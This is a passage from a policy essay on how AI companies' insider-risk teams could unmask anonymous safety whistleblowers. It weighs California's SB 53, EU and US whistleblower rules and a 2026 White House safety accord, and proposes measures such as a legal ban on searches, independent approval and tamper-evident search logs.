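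The numbers more than doubled at both companies, but it is unclear whether Revelio Labs counted people hired or jobs advertised. A former US Secret Service agent told Miao's source that the companies were struggling to fill these jobs, and a job advertised three times without success might count as three. Both companies are also growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened even if insider risk had not become more important to them.

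In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. It recently advertised for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. The investigator looks for evidence in system logs, access records and interviews, and works with human resources, lawyers and sometimes the police.

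Anthropic's insider-risk investigators conduct "sensitive interviews" with employees, and the company expects them to use its AI system, Claude, to speed up their investigations. This suggests that AI is becoming an ordinary part of this work at more than one company, though it does not mean Anthropic uses Claude to look for journalists' sources.

#### The security case

AI companies have good reasons to employ insider-risk staff. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned during training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for the training. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* describes protecting the weights and other software details as the job of OpenAI's insider-risk team. A stolen copy would also lack whatever controls the company had placed around the original, so the theft could endanger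 the public as well as the company's profits.

Foreign governments are an obvious suspect when AI companies investigate leaks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there. It also warned that state-backed groups or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

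Miao writes that somebody found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind the television in a meeting room used by OpenAI's executives. Free Press Journal reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging the room. It places the arrest some weeks before the dismissals, whereas Miao dates the discovery to about October. Neither account establishes who the recording was for. If the allegation is true, the threat came from inside the company, and ordinary defences against hackers would not have stopped it.

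Other incidents are weaker support for watching employees, because better monitoring of staff would not have prevented them. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of its AI designs. More recently, the security company Cathedral took part in an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent went through software supplied by other companies to reach meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that only a limited number of systems were affected, and that the agent did not reach the company's model weights or code.

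The measures can also intrude on employees' private lives. The chief security officer of Verkada, which sells security systems, recommends that firms whose work affects national security check applicants' finances and social media, use lie detectors where necessary, and repeat the financial checks after hiring. Such measures may be justifiable for the few people who can copy a model's weights, but they are much harder to justify for everyone who might talk to a reporter.

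### Why a whistleblower at an AI company is easy to find

Anonymous sources at AI companies are unusually easy to identify, partly because few people know any given fact. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter and that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

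Such restrictions are a sensible defence against spies, but they also shorten the list of suspects after a leak. Suppose 12 people know that a model failed a safety test, and four of them argued in meetings that the company should delay its release. If the result appears in a newspaper, managers will suspect those four first. But the source could easily be one of the other eight, someone who kept quiet in meetings because they planned to speak anonymously.

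Almost all of the work also takes place on systems that keep records. A nurse at West Suffolk could learn about the anaesthetist in a corridor, but an AI researcher usually learns about a test result by opening a file, reading a channel or running a program, each of which can leave a record of who did it and when. Both companies have advertised for people with experience of tools that collect security logs, detect sensitive data leaving the company and flag employees whose behaviour suddenly changes.

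The last kind of tool could be a particular problem for whistleblowers. Somebody preparing a careful report may open documents outside their usual work, read old messages and save copies, much as a thief would. The activity alone does not show whether the person intends to send the files to a safety regulator or to a competitor, so software that looks for unusual behaviour might flag a whistleblower before they have reported anything.

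Finally, one team may deal with both espionage and leaks to the press. The two jobs use the same logs and many of the same skills, so combining them saves money. Experienced investigators would also probably make fewer basic mistakes than the executives at West Suffolk did. A spy could pretend to be a whistleblower, in which case someone who understands espionage should look at the evidence.

A team built to catch spies may treat every disclosure as hostile. Investigators looking for a foreign agent have good reason to tell few colleagues and avoid warning the suspect. If they use the same methods to find someone who reported a danger, people outside the team may never learn that the search took place. Whether the employee has any protection then depends on how the case was classified at the start, perhaps by one person.

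Security staff also have little power to refuse an order. A security recruiter quoted by Miao says that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they want. The recruiter was talking about executives who ignore the risk that spies will target them personally, but Barclays had the same problem when its security department accepted Staley's word that he had clearance. An AI company's chief executive would have far better tools for identifying a whistleblower than Staley did.

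### Other companies, and the absence of a regulator's case

There is little public evidence about leak investigations at other AI developers. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. It did not explain how it had identified them, and nothing suggests that most of them were reporting wrongdoing. Meta has many businesses besides AI, so the dismissals may have little to do with AI development.

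There seems to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of Google, xAI or Anthropic trying to identify someone who reported a danger from AI. Such searches may be rare, or the companies may have kept them quiet. A search by one person typing questions into a program would be especially unlikely to become public.

No regulator is publicly known to have examined an attempt to unmask a whistleblower at an AI company. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, were already investigating OpenAI when it dismissed the three researchers. The attorney general had subpoenaed the company in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models, and the FTC was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan does not describe either inquiry as covering the dismissals or the search that preceded them. Casar said he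 would demand information from OpenAI, but one member of Congress acting alone cannot compel a company to answer.

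## Measures that could deter unmasking at AI companies

Suppose the board of an AI company receives an unsigned memo. According to the memo, the company is about to release a model without repeating a safety test that its published safety framework requires. The memo quotes a result that only eight employees have seen. The chief executive, who approved the release date, asks the head of the insider-risk team to find out which of the eight wrote the memo.

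The chief executive has the same conflict of interest that Staley had, but can search much more easily. With a tool like the one OpenAI reportedly uses, one officer could compare the file records of eight people in an afternoon. The directors are entitled to see what is in the memo, so this is not a leak investigation either.

### What the law forbids now

The most specific law is California's *SB 53*, enacted in 2025, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids these developers from using rules, policies or contracts to prevent covered employees from reporting certain dangers or to retaliate against them for doing so. The section protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, but not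 reports to journalists or outside safety groups.

Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The eight-person memo would probably qualify without meeting that threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can also report a developer for not complying with its own safety framework.

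The section does not expressly forbid the developer from looking for the author, but a lawyer could try two arguments. First, SB 53 requires large developers to provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees "may anonymously disclose" a danger, and a company that traces the people who use this process arguably does not provide one. This argument is decent, but it would not help someone who sent a memo straight to the board.

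The other argument, that searching for a whistleblower prevents people from reporting, is weaker because of the wording. The SEC could charge HomeStreet under a rule against "any action to impede" communication with SEC staff, whereas the California section covers rules, policies and contracts that "prevent" reporting. One order from a chief executive is hardly a policy, and it may frighten employees without preventing anyone from reporting.

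SB 53 also requires large developers to share anonymous reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. The exception removes the duty to share a report with the accused person but does not forbid sharing it. A similar rule at Barclays would therefore not have barred anyone from showing Staley the First Letter.

The section sets no fine. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees, and a court can order the employer to stop while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue that order, the court must consider the chilling effect on other employees. Once an employee shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rights help someone who has lost a job, but a company would probably owe nothing for a search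 that finds nobody.

Legislators also narrowed the law before passing it. According to the California Assembly, amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and reduced the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes an advocate who complained that the protections now cover "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

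In November 2025, the European Commission launched a reporting tool that gives whistleblowers a channel outside their employer. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, runs the tool. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can report anonymously, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

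The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act does not protect users from their employers. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that reports about the AI Act would come under the EU's whistleblower directive from 2 August 2026. The directive does not separately ban employers from trying to identify a whistleblower, though a prosecutor might argue that an aggressive search hinders reporting, which member states must penalise. A researcher in San Francisco could probably use the tool if their employer supplies models in Europe, but would find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer.

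The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in May 2025, and it is still in a Senate committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1792*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that this gives the protections their best chance of a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in mid-October that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill. The protections will become law this way only if both chambers agree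 on a final text that includes them.

Grassley's bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That is a lower threshold than California's, but the bill might not cover the eight-person memo if the memo alleges only that the company broke its safety framework. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the bill could fail to protect employees who report breaches of state AI law and contractors who test models. The bill's remedies are for retaliation, and neither analysis describes a ban on searching for the whistleblower.

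| Rule | Does it forbid the search? | Does it forbid retaliation? | Who could act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not expressly | Yes, for covered employees | A court, by ordering the employer to stop and awarding legal fees |
| EU whistleblower directive | Not expressly; a search might count as hindering a report | Yes | National authorities and courts, under each country's penalties |
| AI Office reporting tool | No | No | Nobody, since it is only a channel |
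| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Apparently not | Yes, if Congress passes it | The Labor Department or a federal court |

An insider-risk officer who looked up the law would therefore find good reasons not to help fire the author, but little that clearly forbids identifying them.

### What a company's own promise would have to cover

A company can promise more than the law requires, including that nobody will try to identify an anonymous reporter. Employees comparing the whistleblowing policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers should look for an explicit statement of this, because promises of confidentiality and no retaliation don't replace it. A promise of confidentiality bars the person who receives a report from passing on a name they know, but it doesn't bar anyone else from working the name out.

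It also matters whom the promise binds. If only the compliance department makes it, the security team can say that it promised nothing. Other policies, such as a privacy policy that allows workplace investigations, may permit what this one forbids. A clear promise might read:

> Nobody acting for the company, including the security team and the chief executive, may take any step to identify the author of an anonymous report unless the board's independent committee has approved that step in writing. This rule overrides any policy that allows the company to use its records in investigations.

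The company should also require the board's approval to change the clause, so that the chief executive can't rewrite the policy alone and then search for a whistleblower. Publishing the clause would take almost no effort, because SB 53 already requires developers to notify employees of their whistleblowing rights and the company could add the clause to that notice.

Such a promise is necessary but may not be enough, since Barclays already had a rule against searches like Staley's.

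### Six measures

#### A legal ban on searching

Japan's ban is a useful precedent because it is short. California could add a similar sentence to SB 53, forbidding developers to take any step to identify an anonymous reporter unless an independent person approves it. If the chief executive asked for an unapproved search, the insider-risk officer could simply reply that the law forbids it. The ban would apply even if the search failed to identify the reporter.

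The strongest objection to a ban on unmasking whistleblowers is that a thief could abuse it. An employee might copy a model's weights, attach a paragraph about safety, and claim that nobody may look for them. But the ban needs to protect only the report. If weights leave the company, investigators should be free to trace the copy, starting with the systems that held the weights rather than with the question of who wrote the report. Both inquiries may lead to the same person, but searching for the report's author also frightens employees who have stolen nothing.

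Leaks to journalists are harder to protect, because one article can reveal both a danger and a valuable technique. Legislators would probably find it easier to pass a ban on unmasking that covers only people who report to the board, a regulator or an appointed auditor. That would leave many journalists' sources exposed, but it would cover the eight-person memo, and an employee who writes to the company's own directors doesn't give trade secrets to a competitor.

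#### Personal liability for whoever orders the search

British regulators could fine Staley because British rules hold named senior bankers personally accountable. SB 53's whistleblower section covers the developer but not the executive who orders a search for a whistleblower. Boards could partly fill this gap with contracts under which an executive who orders such a search without approval could lose some of the shares the company has promised but not yet handed over.

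Forfeiting shares could be a much larger penalty than a fine. Suppose a chief executive is due to receive $40 million in shares and would lose a quarter of them if caught. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected loss is $1 million, compared with $100,000 for a personal fine of $1 million. The company pays nothing unless executives demand higher salaries in return for accepting the clause.

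Executives might become so cautious that they fail to investigate real spies. To avoid this, the clause should penalise only those who bypass the approval process. A harder problem is that a board may not enforce the clause, especially against a founder who controls most of the votes. An outside arbitrator could decide whether the executive broke the rule, but somebody would still have to bring the case.

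#### Independent approval and a record nobody can quietly change

The earlier procedure for deciding on a search required written approval from an independent person. An AI company can enforce this requirement in its software. The investigation tool would block any search of employees' records until the approver, such as an outside director, entered a code for that search. The approver would see the reason for the search, the people and files it covers, and when the permission expires.

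The tool would also record every search automatically. To make the record tamper-evident, it would add a "hash" to each entry, a short code calculated from the text of the entry and the hash of the entry before it:

*hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

If somebody later alters entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. An administrator could hide this by recalculating every later hash, so the company would send the newest hash to an outsider every day. If the record no longer produces the hashes the outsider holds, somebody has changed it. The outsider does not need to read the entries, which might contain clues to a whistleblower's identity. The public logs that browsers use to check websites' security certificates rely on a similar technique.

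The cost is modest. If a company investigates 50 leaks a year and the approver spends three hours on each at $1,000 an hour, the total is $150,000 a year, which is less than the lowest salary OpenAI recently advertised for one senior security investigator.

Security staff would reasonably object that waiting for a director's approval could delay their response to espionage. The company can let them act first to contain the damage, by blocking a transfer, suspending an account or preserving logs that the system would otherwise delete. They would need approval only to search the records for the name of a person who made a report, and a director on call could usually decide on that within hours.

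The larger weakness is that the record covers only searches made through the tool. An administrator might copy someone's mailbox directly, or a manager might search for the author without using a computer. The company should therefore put the same lock and record on its email, messaging and file systems. This is more expensive but removes the easiest ways around the tool.

#### A right and a duty to refuse

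An executive who orders the unmasking of a whistleblower normally needs someone in security to carry it out. If Barclays had required its security staff to refuse any search for a whistleblower's identity without written approval, Staley's verbal order would not have been enough.

A right to refuse an unapproved search is probably too weak by itself, because few people refuse a chief executive who can dismiss them. A duty to refuse works better because obeying then also puts the officer's job at risk. The officer can give the chief executive that reason without accusing him of anything. Software that blocks unapproved searches works best, since it doesn't depend on the officer's courage.

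The officer also needs protection after refusing an order. SB 53 may not provide it, because the law mainly covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and refusing an order is not the same as reporting a danger. A company can fix this in its own policy by treating a refusal as a whistleblower's report and sending it directly to the board's committee. The main drawback is that the officer may occasionally refuse wrongly, but the approver can quickly overrule the refusal.

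#### Reporting attempts to the board or a regulator

Barclays had to tell its British regulators each year about every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. AI companies could do the same with little extra work, particularly if they already log such attempts automatically. SB 53 already requires large developers to share anonymous reports and their responses with directors every quarter. They could add how many searches for a whistleblower's identity were requested, approved, refused or run without approval.

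The figures are more informative if they include requests. A report of four requests and four refusals, for instance, is evidence that the control works, and would also lead a sensible director to ask who is making the requests.

The strongest objection to relying on this measure is that executives who hide a search will also leave it out of the report. The head of security should therefore sign the report personally, and an outsider should compare it with the record. Even a measure that only reveals searches later can help prevent them, because it makes executives who order one more likely to face consequences.

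#### A channel whose records the company does not hold

If an employee reports through the company's own website, the company may have a record of who opened the page. The AI Office's tool avoids that problem as long as the employee doesn't use a work device. SB 53 also lets covered employees use a state hotline.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that a regulator must be able to test whether a report about a dangerous model is true, and notes that California's attorney general is hiring an AI expert. The main difficulty is providing that expertise. A small, badly staffed office could leave an urgent warning unread for weeks. An independent intermediary that passes reports to the company's board would be faster, since the board might stop a release the same day.

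An outside channel hides how a report arrived, but the report's contents may still identify its author. The company can see who opened the test results, and only eight people did. An intermediary could rewrite the memo to remove the author's style and leave out details that only a few people know. A regulator that received the memo could ask several developers for their recent test results, so that the request would not point to one company's employee. These steps are slower, and a board may take a vague warning less seriously than an exact one.

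### What happens to the chief executive's request

Suppose the company has adopted all six measures. The chief executive may never make the request, because he would lose a quarter of his unvested shares if the board found out. If he is too angry to care, or is sure that nobody will talk, he calls the head of insider risk and says that somebody is leaking.

She asks for the written approval. He says the matter is urgent and the company's lawyers have cleared it. Even if she believes him, she cannot start the search, because only an outside director has the code. Of the measures, the software lock most reliably stops the request. The ban and the duty to refuse support it, because they give her a reason to say no and make it dangerous for her to look for a way around the lock.

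The director who receives the request asks what the chief executive would do with the name. The chief executive wants to know whether the author has misunderstood the test schedule. The director refuses, replying that the board can compare the schedule with the safety framework without questioning the author. The refusal goes into the record and the quarterly report.

The chief executive could still bypass the security team by asking a friendly engineer for the list of people who opened the test result. If the file system keeps its own record of queries, the auditor may notice the engineer's query at the next check, perhaps two months later. By then the chief executive may already have a name. The record and the quarterly report can therefore reveal the search but not prevent it, though they allow the board to ask about any dismissal that followed.

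He could also call the eight people into his office one at a time and ask whether they wrote the memo. No software can prevent that. Questioning them would break the ban, and any of the eight could report it to the board, but each would have to decide on the spot whether to lie, confess or refuse to answer. The company should tell staff in advance that they may decline such questions and that nobody may treat a refusal as evidence.

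If every measure fails, or the chief executive guesses, the author's protection depends on what the executive can do next. Suppose three of the eight had argued in meetings for a delay, and he pushes all three out. If each of the eight is equally likely to be the author, there is a five-in-eight chance that he has punished three people who had nothing to do with the memo. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for disclosing information, but an employee he wrongly suspects has not disclosed any. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force, also covers workers whose employer merely believes they reported something, but it mostly concerns reports of lawbreaking.

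The board can protect all eight without knowing who wrote the memo. For a year, it could require its independent committee's approval for any dismissal, demotion or unwanted transfer in the safety department. Because the rule would cover the whole department, nobody would have to draw up a list of suspects. The committee could still approve a dismissal when the evidence predates the memo or has nothing to do with it, which addresses the complaint managers would make that the rule protects poor performers. Japan uses similar reasoning when it presumes that a dismissal within a year of a report is retaliation.

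Even this has limits, because a manager can stop inviting someone to meetings or give them dull work, and a committee will rarely hear about it. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination and unrelated to her concerns. She denies this. They point out that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a dispute. Proving it would be harder still for an employee who never signed the report and whose employer denies knowing that they wrote it.

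### Whether the White House accord could help

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that developers should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

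The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by the same date.

Companies could use these arrangements to implement several of the measures with little extra work. The board committee could approve or refuse searches and receive the quarterly figures. The auditor could hold the daily hashes, compare the record with the company's report, and privately ask the head of security whether anyone had requested an unapproved search. A company could write the ban and the duty to refuse into its internal standards.

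The accord's controls apply to models, such as preventing a model from hacking other systems, and not to how companies treat their staff, so a company could refuse to discuss its leak investigations with the auditor. But the internal team must check that the company detects and fixes problems, and employees often notice problems first. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who checks whether warnings reach the board has good reason to ask whether anyone tries to identify the people who send them.

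Conversations between auditors and staff also need protection. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR may make employees at other companies hesitate to speak freely to an auditor, whoever is right. Each audit contract should state what employees may tell the auditor and forbid the company from tracing those conversations. Without such a clause, the accord could lead security teams to monitor employees who talk to auditors.

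Relying on the accord alone would be unwise. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". A chief executive who ignored a search rule adopted under the accord would have broken a promise, and the board would have to decide how seriously to treat the breach.

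Congress could turn the promises into law, which the accord acknowledges may eventually make sense. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) already covers independent audits and protection for AI whistleblowers in neighbouring sections. Congress could link these sections by requiring auditors to inspect each company's record of searches. But Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as opposed to federal legislation on AI safety, so the nearest opportunity for now is the internal standards due on 31 January. Any of the six companies could include a ban on such searches in those standards without waiting for the others.
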